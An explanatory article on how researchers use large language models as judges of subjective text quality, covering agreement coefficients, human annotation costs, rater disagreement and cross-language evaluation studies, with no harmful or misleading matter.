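# Using LLM judges to rate subjective text quality when human raters are scarce

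## What an LLM judge is and how its judgments are measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers use to evaluate text, usually text that another language model wrote. The judge receives a passage and instructions about what to look for, and returns a score, a label or a choice between two candidates. Researchers use judges for qualities that can't be checked against an answer key, such as fluency, tone or coherence. The older methods were to pay people to read every text, or to count the words that a text shares with a reference answer.

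Suppose a team has built a customer-service chatbot that replies in ten languages, and wants to know whether the replies are fluent and have the right tone. It has 300 replies in each language, but native readers for only three of the languages, including English. The other seven include Amharic and Khmer. The team can try to hire readers, leave those seven languages unrated, or have an LLM judge rate all 3,000 replies overnight. The judge will return a score for Khmer just as it does for English, but the team can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects the quality of the replies.

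### One judge call

The team's program sends the judge one reply at a time. The prompt, which is all the text the model receives, contains an instruction to rate fluency, a rubric, the customer's question and the chatbot's reply. The rubric is a set of written criteria for each score. On a scale of 1 to 5, a 5 might mean that a native reader would notice nothing odd, and a 2 that the reader has to guess the meaning in places. The prompt also specifies the format of the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a template with instructions to write a short explanation first and then give a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets.

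A judge's output is ordinary prose, with the rating in brackets so that a script can find it and store it as the verdict. The explanation has no further effect on the score. If the script finds no valid number, the call is a parse failure, and the team has to decide how to handle the missing verdict. The script then averages the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues averaged 160 per chatbot, two for each of 80 questions. A fluency score of 4.3 for Khmer would be the mean of 300 such verdicts.

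Prompts vary a good deal around this pattern. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz et al., 2026), a survey of judging across languages, describes prompts that add a reference answer or definitions of the labels, and others that ask for a ranking or a written assessment instead of a score. The most important distinction in vocabulary is between pointwise and pairwise judging. A pointwise judge scores one text at a time on a fixed scale. A pairwise judge compares two texts and either picks the better one or scores both. Zheng and colleagues noted drawbacks to each. In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between two texts and may shift when the team changes the judge model.

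An LLM judge can return different verdicts on identical calls because the software chooses its words partly at random. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature (T) changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the judge has written its explanation and now gives the score "4" a probability of 0.6 and "3" a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1, it returns a 3 in four runs out of ten on average. At 0.5, the probability of a 4 rises to 0.69, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. The explanation can also vary between runs, and because the judge writes it before the score,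 a different explanation can change the probability of each score.

Researchers run LLM judges at different temperatures. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 1, the API default. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran all 21 of their judges at temperature 0.

### From word overlap to LLM judges

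Before 2023, the usual automatic measures were BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization. Both count the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, which a person has normally written in advance. This works fairly well when there are only a few good ways to word the answer, but an open question to a chatbot can be answered well in many ways. If the reference is "I'm sorry, the shop is closed on Sundays", then "Unfortunately, we don't open again until Monday" shares no words with it despite being a good answer, while "I'm sorry, the shop is open on Sundays" shares nearly all of them and is wrong. Most open-ended questions also have no reference text, and the chatbot team has nobody to write one in the seven languages for which it has no readers.

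Zheng and colleagues coined the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" and were the first to test the idea systematically. They wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics, and collected answers from six chatbots. Then they asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better of two answers, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person in 85% of votes and two people agreed with each other in 81%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

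The often-repeated figure of "over 80% agreement" comes from Zheng and colleagues' tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model, in English. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is based on only 859 of 1,343 votes because it leaves out the close calls, which were ties or pairs on which GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. With those included, agreement was 66%, against 63% between people and 33% for guessing. GPT-4 still agreed with a person about as often as another person did, but both rates were much lower. Agreement also rose from 70% when the two chatbots were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. Each vote combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one overall preference, so the 85% is a poor guide to how well GPT-4 could have rated fluency by itself.

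### Reliability, agreement and validity

Evaluating an LLM judge involves several questions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes the basic distinction, between reliability and validity, from measurement theory in the social sciences. Random error scatters repeated measurements of the same thing, which lowers reliability. Systematic error shifts the measurements in the same direction every time, which lowers validity, the extent to which the scores capture the quality the researcher wants to measure.

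For LLM judges it helps to keep four properties apart:

- Run-to-run reliability is how far the same judge, given the same input and settings again, returns the same verdict.
- Agreement between judges is how far different judge models return the same verdict on the same text.
- Agreement with people is how far the judge's verdicts match those of human raters.
- Validity is whether the scores measure fluency, or tone, or whatever the rubric names.

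A judge that gives every text a 4 is useless, since it would give a 4 even to a page of gibberish. Yet its run-to-run reliability is perfect, and so is its agreement with another judge that does the same. If most of the chatbot's replies deserve a 4, it will also match human raters most of the time.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether a judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and changes it when an edit alters that quality. The paper compares a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Its example of a quality is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins" should change the verdict, but tidying the sentence's style should not. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim stronger. Across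 seven judge models, with thresholds set so that each judge was at least 90% stable, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed for only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. A stable judge was evidently not always sensitive to meaningful changes, though the test covers only overclaiming, and a judge that misses that might still notice clumsy grammar.

Real judges can also be stable and wrong in a particular direction. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested judges on pairwise questions, showing each pair in both orders, so a judge with no preference for position would pick the reply in the first slot half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest run-to-run reliability (0.992) of the 16 judges that went through both tests. Its rate of picking the first slot was also 19 percentage points away from half, further than any other judge's. Repeating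 the run would not have exposed this bias, because the judge showed it consistently.

Agreement with people is better evidence of validity, but it doesn't prove it. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. A judge and a rater might both mark down a fluent reply because it is in a regional dialect. The chatbot team's more pressing problem is that it can measure agreement with people in only three languages. In the other seven, it can rerun the judge and compare it with a second model, but a judge could pass both checks and still rate quality wrongly. The team also can't assume that the English results carry over, since Doğruöz and colleagues report that judges are less consistent in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training.

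### Agreement coefficients

Raw percentages of agreement flatter the raters when one label is common. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 replies good or bad. Each calls 80 of them good, and they agree on 80:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Now imagine that neither had read a word, and each had simply called 80% of the replies good at random. Both would say "good" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the replies and "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree on 0.68 of them by luck. Cohen's kappa, the most common agreement coefficient, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available:

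κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The table shows why 0.375 is a fair score despite the 80% agreement. Of the 30 replies that at least one rater called bad, both called only 10 bad. If the team wants the judge to find bad replies, agreement on those replies matters most.

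A drawback of the correction is that kappa depends on how common each label is. If each rater had called half of the replies good, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. When nearly all replies get the same label, kappa can be close to zero even though the raters rarely disagree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the raw percentage next to the coefficients for this reason, which seems sensible.

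Measuring agreement with kappa also changes how reliable judges appear. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets. GPT-4o had the highest average kappa on the datasets with categorical labels, at 0.28. Its kappa was 0.84 on ordinary instruction-following examples but −0.24 on one set of safety judgments, which means it agreed with the human annotators less often than expected by chance.

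A raw agreement percentage and a kappa reported side by side may not cover the same comparisons. In April 2026 Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice in 84.9% of comparisons on the questions from Zheng and colleagues, but with a kappa of only 0.511. They attributed the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it, because with three equally common labels (first, second, tie), 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure excludes the pairs that people called ties, while the kappa appears to include them, and judges and people disagree most on ties.

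Kappa in its basic form takes two raters and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and can count a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) proposed it as a standard measure in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. On the 100 replies above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, used alpha for both a judge's agreement with itself over repeated runs and its agreement with people, so readers who see an "alpha of 0.8" have to check which it describes. The intraclass correlation, for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from the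 raters or noise.

By custom, researchers treat an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data below that. These cutoffs are not derived mathematically. Artstein and Poesio recount a long argument over what level is acceptable. One difficulty was that two ways of computing chance agreement could put the same data on opposite sides of 0.67. The sensible threshold depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

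The coefficients also depend on how much the texts differ in quality. Zhu demonstrated this with KR-20, a related measure of how consistently the lines of a yes/no checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-line checklists and got 4.72% of the individual verdicts wrong, but its KR-20 was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 from error-free labels. In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate fixed and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68. The same effect can occur with alpha and the intraclass correlation. If the chatbot's Polish replies are all about equally good, agreement can be lower in Polish than in English even though the judge makes no more mistakes in Polish. The team would need to compare the spread of human scores in each language before concluding that the judge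 is less accurate in Polish.

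## What human annotation costs and what a judge saves

Checking an LLM judge in Polish or Khmer requires people who read the language, and their cost is often the reason for using a judge. This work, called annotation, covers scoring texts, labelling them and marking their errors. Published prices range from about 8 cents to nearly $5 per human judgment, so the saving depends heavily on which kind of human rating the judge replaces.

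### The parts of the bill

Human annotation costs include finding, testing and training readers of each language, as well as wages for the rating itself. *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for a dataset of replies to rumours on X in nine languages. The team found native speakers through universities and research institutes they already knew, and trained them in a 40-minute online session. Each candidate then labelled 60 test items, and the team kept those who mostly agreed with three expert researchers. Two people labelled each reply, and a third labelled the replies on which they disagreed. The work took about 405 hours and cost about $8,150, at $20 an hour. The test items were all in English, which kept the screening cheap, but meant it tested only whether candidates understood the task and not how well they read other languages, such as Czech.

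Marking errors in translations demands more of raters. For *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) recruited professional translators through an editing test and an interview. The translators then learned a set of error categories and a severity scale, and attended a calibration session, where raters discuss a few examples until they apply the scale the same way. Much of this has to be repeated for each new language pair.

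Most projects also need several ratings per text because readers disagree, and three raters triple the wage bill. Quality control adds to the cost, since raters must also be paid to read test items. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) included 12 deliberately garbled translations for every 100 passages to check whether raters were paying attention. Mistakes also raise the price of each correct label. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowdworkers (people hired through an online marketplace) cost $40.98 per 100 examples but $59.82 per 100 correct ones.

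Careful rating is also slow. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) compares three groups of people who rated English-to-Russian translations from WMT, the annual machine translation conference. WMT's own raters took a median of 34 seconds per passage and marked 0.65 errors on average. Trained non-experts following the same procedure took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Professional translators using a more detailed procedure took more than six minutes and marked 4.66. The extra errors helped distinguish translation systems by quality. WMT's ratings sorted eight systems into only two statistically distinct groups, while the non-experts' ratings sorted them into six and the translators' into seven. Quick human ratings can therefore be a poor standard for testing a judge.

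### Prices and accuracy side by side

In October 2026 Popov and colleagues published prices and accuracy for human annotators and LLM judges on the same task. They used 300 English passages from WMT with two Russian translations of each, for a total of 600 translations. Three professional translators independently marked the errors in every translation and scored its accuracy and fluency. Non-experts, native Russian speakers with good English but no translation training, did the same, as did the judges, whose prompts contained short instructions and two worked examples. One judge used three models, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each writing a report and Claude merging them.

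The costs below are for rating 10,000 translations once.

| Evaluator | Cost | Hours of human work | Error-span F1 | Overall ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translator | $48,920 | 3,542 | 45.5 | 75.3 |
| Non-expert, two translations side by side | $6,500 | 1,625 | 42.8 | 68.0 |
| Non-expert, one translation at a time | $6,865 | 1,717 | 37.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $20 | – | 43.4 | 68.0 |
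| GPT-4.1 | $60 | – | 48.5 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | $85 | – | 48.7 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $345 | – | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $385 | – | 47.9 | 74.7 |
| Three-model judge | $1,720 | – | 52.1 | 69.3 |

Error-span F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the evaluator's marked errors that match an expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's errors that the evaluator found. The ranking column shows how often the evaluator and an expert favored the same translation of a passage, based on their error marks, weighted by severity. For the top row, Popov and colleagues compared one of the three translators with the other two.

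These results strongly support using judges. The three-model judge found 60.3% of the errors that an expert had marked, while another expert found only 46.8%, with about the same precision. The judge was also slightly better than an expert at picking the more fluent translation (73.7% against 70.0%). Even a single GPT-5.4 call beat the non-experts at finding errors and roughly matched them on overall ranking, for about an eightieth of the price.

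The abstract gives the saving from using judges instead of experts as roughly 20-fold, but the body of the paper gives 28-fold, which matches the costs of $48,920 for experts and $1,720 for judges. The cheapest non-experts cost only four times as much as the three-model judge.

The experts were still ahead on overall ranking, by 75.3% to 69.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself came close to them at 74.7%, for less than a quarter of the price of the three-model judge. Some of that result may be luck, because Gemini was the best of twelve models on this measure and each percentage, based on 300 pairs, has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The choice of model also matters a good deal. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked more than twice as many errors as the experts, and its F1 was only 24.6.

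The judges' lead in finding errors depends on the rule for counting a match. In the table, two marks match if they overlap by at least one character. Popov and colleagues also tried a rule that gives credit in proportion to the overlap, which penalizes a judge for highlighting half a sentence when one word is wrong. Under that rule, the experts' F1 falls to about 40, Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 39.6 and Claude Opus 4.6's to 36.8. So the judges often found the right place but marked its boundaries loosely, which matters little to a team that only wants a score.

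A more serious limit is the choice of languages. The main study covers only English to Russian, which has plenty of training data. Popov and colleagues also tested the same judges on five other pairs, using existing human annotations as the standard. The three-model judge had a higher F1 than a second human annotator on English–German, Chinese–English and Czech–German, but a lower F1 on English–Italian and English–Chinese. None of these languages is low-resource, so the study gives the chatbot team decent evidence about Polish but almost none about Khmer.

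The judge prices also leave out the cost of checking that the judges work. Three expert ratings of 600 translations cost about $8,800 at the study's own rate, a hundred times the cost of running GPT-5.4 on 10,000 translations. A team that moves to a new language also needs at least some human ratings in that language, though far fewer than a full evaluation would take. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* argues that the price of model access is a poor measure of true cost because it may not reflect the energy and other resources used.

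### A budget for ten languages

Suppose a team wants ratings for 500 texts in each of ten languages, with three people rating each text, for a total of 15,000 ratings. Based on Popov and colleagues' figures, this would cost about $73,000 with experts or $10,000 with non-experts. Rating each text once with GPT-5.4 would take 5,000 calls and cost about $43, or at most about $430 if the texts were ten times as long.

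The human totals change a lot with the assumptions:

| Work and hourly wage | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts marking errors, $13.81 | 5,313 | $73,400 |
| Experts marking errors, $20 | 5,313 | $106,300 |
| Non-experts marking errors, $4 | 2,438 | $9,750 |
| Non-experts marking errors, $20 | 2,438 | $48,750 |
| One quick label per text, 90 seconds, $20 | 375 | $7,500 |

The wages of $13.81 and $4 come from dividing Popov and colleagues' costs by their hours. They describe the experts' hourly pay as about double the non-experts', which doesn't match these figures. At the $20 that Li and colleagues paid, the non-expert budget would be five times as large. The 90 seconds in the last row also comes from their project, which produced more than 15,000 labels in 405 hours.

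The time per judgment can matter more than the wage. Quick labels at $20 an hour cost about a tenth as much per judgment as expert error marking at $14 an hour, so a team should decide how much detail it needs before it asks for a price. It should budget with the average time per text rather than the median, because a few slow cases can raise the average a lot. Popov and colleagues' experts took a median of 14 minutes per translation, but their total hours work out to an average of 21 minutes.

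Hourly rates for annotators vary with country and expertise. Raters hired through the freelancing site Upwork for *VoxSumm* (Jeon, Maltais and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of spoken news summaries, earned $9 an hour. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal advice, a Chinese annotation service charged $7 an hour for undergraduates and $15 for legal experts with master's degrees. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. A judge saves far more when it replaces an oncologist than when it replaces a student, but its mistakes are also harder for the team to notice.

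With simple labels, the saving depends mostly on the model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, people labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a much smaller saving with the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. Labels from three crowdworkers cost £0.41 (about $0.55) per example, and the model would have cost an estimated $0.36, assuming 10,000 tokens each. A model on the researchers' own hardware would have cost at most a quarter of a cent per example.

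### When there are few readers to hire

The chatbot team could probably afford quick judgments in its seven unrated languages. Three ratings for each of 300 replies per language would take about 160 hours in total and cost $3,150 at $20 an hour, with each rater working for about a day. Finding three qualified readers of Khmer and three of Amharic would be harder than paying them.

Online marketplaces don't always have suitable raters. For *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a set of synthetic speech systems, researchers paid 30 native speakers, three for each of ten languages, $80 apiece to rate recordings, for a total of $2,400. They hired raters on Upwork for eight of the languages but used community outreach for Hausa and Yoruba. Both languages have tens of millions of speakers, so a large population evidently doesn't guarantee that raters are easy to find online. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment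 Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) adds that marketplace workers rarely talk to the researchers, which makes it hard to build long-term collaborations with them.

The pool of human raters can be very small. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a plan to evaluate translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two varieties of Oshiwambo, a language spoken in Namibia and Angola. The project has about 40 volunteers and plans to have 5 to 10 of them rate each item in each variety, on a sample of only 50 items. The plan openly puts less weight on academic credentials in order to include more native speakers. That seems right for fluency, since an ordinary reader can tell whether a sentence sounds natural, but it would be riskier for legal or medical texts.

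When raters are scarce, higher pay can buy more hours from the same few people, but it can't quickly produce new readers with the right background. The team also has less freedom to drop a careless rater, and the habits of two or three people can define what counts as good writing in that language.

Cost limits human annotation when a project covers many languages. Jeon and colleagues built their benchmark in 24 languages but had outside raters check the audio in only 10 because of the cost.

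### People revising machine output

A team can stretch a small pool of raters by having a model annotate first and people correct the result. Reported savings vary widely:

- Eight people testing the annotation tool in *AnnoABSA* (2026) took 24 seconds per example with a language model's suggestions and 35 without, a saving of 30%.
- In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators marking the roles that words play in a sentence saved 13%, from 15.0 minutes per sentence to 13.0. They accepted only 6.6% of the suggestions from the model, LOME, without changes.
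- *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports a saving of 65%, with 24 hours of work instead of 69. The 69 hours is an estimate, since nobody did the full job by hand.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the idea on translation ratings. GPT-4 highlighted possible errors, and professional translators corrected the highlights and then gave a score. This saved only 10% of the time per passage (52 seconds instead of 58), presumably because the translators still had to read everything. Skipping passages in which GPT-4 found no errors would have saved more, cutting the budget by up to 24% and changing the order of only one pair of translation systems. Skipping carries some risk, because translators did find errors in about one in nine of those passages. For rating fluency, where reading takes most of the time, savings closer to 10% than to 65% seem likely unless the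 team skips some texts altogether.

Raters who see a model's suggestions may defer to them. The largest of these experiments, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), had 410 crowdworkers make more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some of them with suggestions from one of two language models. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but they did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to grade the model, its F1 on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team that tests a judge against people who have seen its verdicts will therefore overestimate it, perhaps by a lot.

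Agreement between raters won't reveal the problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) points out that raters who see the same suggestions may agree because the suggestions influenced them all, and that the remaining errors tend to be systematic rather than random. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, the correlation between two raters' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53 with GPT-4's highlights. They took this as a sign of better ratings, and they had some evidence that the translators were still using their own judgment. When a garbled phrase was deliberately left unmarked, translators who had the highlights caught it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without. But average scores also fell from 81.8 to 76.7 out of 100, and the top-ranked system was itself built on GPT-4.

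Popov and colleagues found a milder shift among experts. After reading the three-model judge's reports, translators raised their error counts from 5.6 to 7.0 per passage and lowered their fluency scores from 74.8 to 72.1, still above the judge's score of 59.7. The study had no independent standard for checking whether the revised ratings were better.

A team can keep annotators' first judgments independent by showing them the model's answer only after they have recorded their own, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. The team needs those independent judgments to test a judge. The model can still catch things that the annotators missed, but working in this order gives up most of the time saving.

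### How researchers report their raters

Readers of a paper that reports "agreement with humans" often can't find out who the humans were. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from the main language-technology conferences between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave some account of where the annotators came from for about 90% of the tasks, and the number of items for 86%. But they reported the annotators' proficiency in the language for only 24.0% of the tasks, and made any mention of training for only 18.7%.

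Reporting improved in some respects between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025. The share of tasks with a specific reported pay rate rose from 18% to 32%, and the share with any reported information on language proficiency rose from 18% to 26%. Documentation was consistently poorer for tasks in which people evaluated a model's output than for tasks that built datasets, and the evaluation studies are the ones a team would consult to decide whether to trust a judge.

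Kunilovskaya and colleagues themselves used a model for most of this work. Twelve academics annotated 41 papers by hand, at an estimated cost of €6,300 in staff time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro processed the rest for €8,300. Gemini agreed with the final human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.61 against 0.59), so individual entries can be wrong. The sample also favours papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, which may make reporting look better than it is. Missing information doesn't mean that the raters lacked training or read the language badly. The dataset also doesn't record which language people were annotating, so it can't be used to check whether reporting is worse for low-resource languages, where it is hardest for outsiders to assume that raters are proficient.

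## Deciding what to measure when readers disagree

Even proficient, well-trained readers often score the same text differently. A team testing a judge against people therefore has to decide whose opinion the judge should reproduce, and that depends partly on why the readers disagree.

### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose three Polish readers rate the tone of a chatbot reply 5, 4 and 1. The third reader may have been tired and misread the reply. The rubric may be unclear about whether tone includes politeness, so that the three rated different things. Or the third reader may dislike companies that use the informal "you". Carelessness and unclear rubrics cause errors, which the team can reduce with checks and better wording. Differences in taste, dialect or culture reflect how readers actually differ, and the team loses that information if it trains raters to hide them.

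Raters may disagree because one of them makes a mistake, because the guidelines force a single label on a mixed sentence, or because the text has more than one reasonable reading. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three. In the study, 24 linguistics students labelled 22 English TED talks, with two students per talk. They decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or appraised a thing. One student marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as neutral, perhaps through fatigue. The guidelines asked for a label for the whole sentence, so when a sentence contained both "furious" and "absolutely", one student labelled the first clause and the other labelled the second. "I think it's been a weird 100 years" could be a comment on the years or,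 less directly, on the people responsible for them.

It takes extra work to tell these causes apart. Careless raters will often give different scores if they rate the same texts again a few weeks later. If raters discuss their disagreements and the team then rewrites the rubric, differences caused by unclear wording should mostly disappear. With detailed rubrics, human agreement in the multilingual dataset MENLO reached 0.84. Differences that remain after both steps are probably real, especially if they vary with the raters' region or age. Imamovic and colleagues had no class time for discussions between annotators, so it's hard to know how much of their students' disagreement would have remained afterward.

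### Four possible targets

If ten readers all give a reply a 3, the mean is 3. If five readers give it a 1 and five give it a 5, the mean is also 3, although nobody thought the reply was average. The first reply is probably bland, while the second pleases half its readers and annoys the rest. Suppose the five who gave a 1 are all over 60, and a professional editor would give the same reply a 4. The correct verdict for this reply then depends on the target:

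| Target | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Expert standard | 4 |
| Average reader | 3 |
| A named group, here readers over 60 | 1 |
| Whole distribution of ratings | Half 1s, half 5s |

An expert standard suits qualities that ordinary readers can't assess, such as the accuracy of legal advice. The average reader's rating is a sensible target for fluency, and a specific group's ratings make sense for a product with a particular audience. Measuring the whole distribution of ratings can reveal that a group of readers is dissatisfied even when the average is good, but it requires many more ratings per text.

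A judge that works for one group of readers may fail for another. Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on graded scales, all their models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They suggested that non-experts rely more on surface features, which models may also pick up best, but called this speculative. In the TED study, the students agreed with each other unusually well on entertainment talks, but their agreement with a senior linguist on those talks was among the lowest.

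That linguist labelled 440 sentences to set the expert standard for three models. The table gives the average Krippendorff's alpha for each comparison, as published in July 2026.

| Compared | Evaluative or not | Feeling | Behaviour | Thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B and the linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
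| Llama 3.3 70B and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models agreed with the linguist more than the students did on all three kinds of evaluation, but this is weak evidence for using LLM judges. None of the agreement values is high. Imamovic and colleagues also chose their prompt by testing three versions against the linguist's labels, which gave the models an advantage, and the students were not native speakers of English. With only one expert, we can't tell whether an alpha of 0.4 is poor or about what a second linguist would have achieved.

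### The ceiling set by human noise

When human scores are noisy, even a perfect judge can't agree with them perfectly. Classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of measurement error, describes a rater's score X as the sum of a true value T and a random error. Here T is the average opinion of all readers. The reliability r is the share of the variation in X that comes from T, or Var(T) / Var(X). If the error is unrelated to T, the correlation between T and X is:

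Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(X)) = √r

If a rater's scores have a reliability of r = 0.5, a perfect predictor of average opinion correlates with that rater at only √0.5 = 0.71. Averaging several raters cancels some of the error. The mean of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which for three raters is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The maximum correlation therefore rises to √0.75 = 0.87 with three raters and 0.95 with ten.

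Two such raters would correlate with each other at only 0.5, so a judge that correlates with one of them at 0.6 predicts that person better than another reader would. Low agreement with one person therefore doesn't by itself mean a judge is bad. Dividing 0.6 by the ceiling of 0.71 gives an estimated correlation of 0.85 with average opinion. A judge that correlates at only 0.2 would still be poor after the same correction.

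Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a human benchmark for some of their 20 datasets by comparing single raters with the combined score of all raters. GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores was close to the benchmark for news summaries (0.59 against 0.62) and above it for generated recipes (0.78 against 0.65). On one set of chatbot conversations, the correlation was far below the benchmark (0.22 against 0.61), so noise in the human ratings can't explain that failure. Although they call the benchmark an upper bound, a judge can exceed it because a single rater is noisy too. With three raters of reliability 0.5, one rater correlates with the group's mean at 0.82, while a judge that predicted the true scores perfectly would reach 0.87.

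The best judge also depended on which quality was being rated. Across the datasets with graded scores, GPT-4o had the highest average correlation with human ratings, at 0.50, but two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency, and every model was poor at judging how engaging a text was. All the models agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is what most judges have to rate. These were 2024 models, tested almost entirely on English or on translation to or from English.

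The ceiling calculation counts every departure from the average as error. If readers over 60 consistently dislike informal replies, their scores lower the reliability just as careless scores would. The correction therefore only makes sense for a team that has chosen the average reader as its target.

### Agreement across 70 language pairs

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, published in October, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) make the broadest recent comparison of human raters and LLM judges across languages. They collected two independent rounds of professional ratings for translations of long web texts in 70 language pairs. The raters marked each error as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into a score. The study also used public WMT data for two language pairs from 2023, rated in much the same way, and 14 from 2025, for which raters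 marked errors and then chose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

For each language pair, Almaghout and colleagues calculated alpha between the human rounds, then replaced each round in turn with a model's ratings and averaged the resulting alphas. They left out passages on which any model's output was unreadable. The table shows how often agreement between the human rounds was significantly higher than agreement with the model, and how often it was significantly lower. The 2025 data have 44 comparisons because most language pairs cover several kinds of text.

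| Model | Data | Model–human higher | No significant difference | Human–human higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 pairs | 25 | 38 | 7 |
| | WMT 2025 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70 pairs | 25 | 34 | 11 |
| | WMT 2025 | 3 | 9 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70 pairs | 10 | 42 | 18 |
| | WMT 2025 | 6 | 15 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70 pairs | 3 | 12 | 55 |
| | WMT 2025 | 3 | 13 | 28 |

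Gemini 2.5 Flash looks like an adequate substitute for a human rater on the 70 pairs, since people agreed with each other significantly better than with the model in only seven. But nearly all the alphas, for both people and models, were below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Human agreement reached that minimum in rare cases, including translation into English from Russian and from Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Almaghout and colleagues doubt that the threshold is realistic for such detailed work. They also note that finding no significant difference doesn't establish that two levels of agreement are equal.

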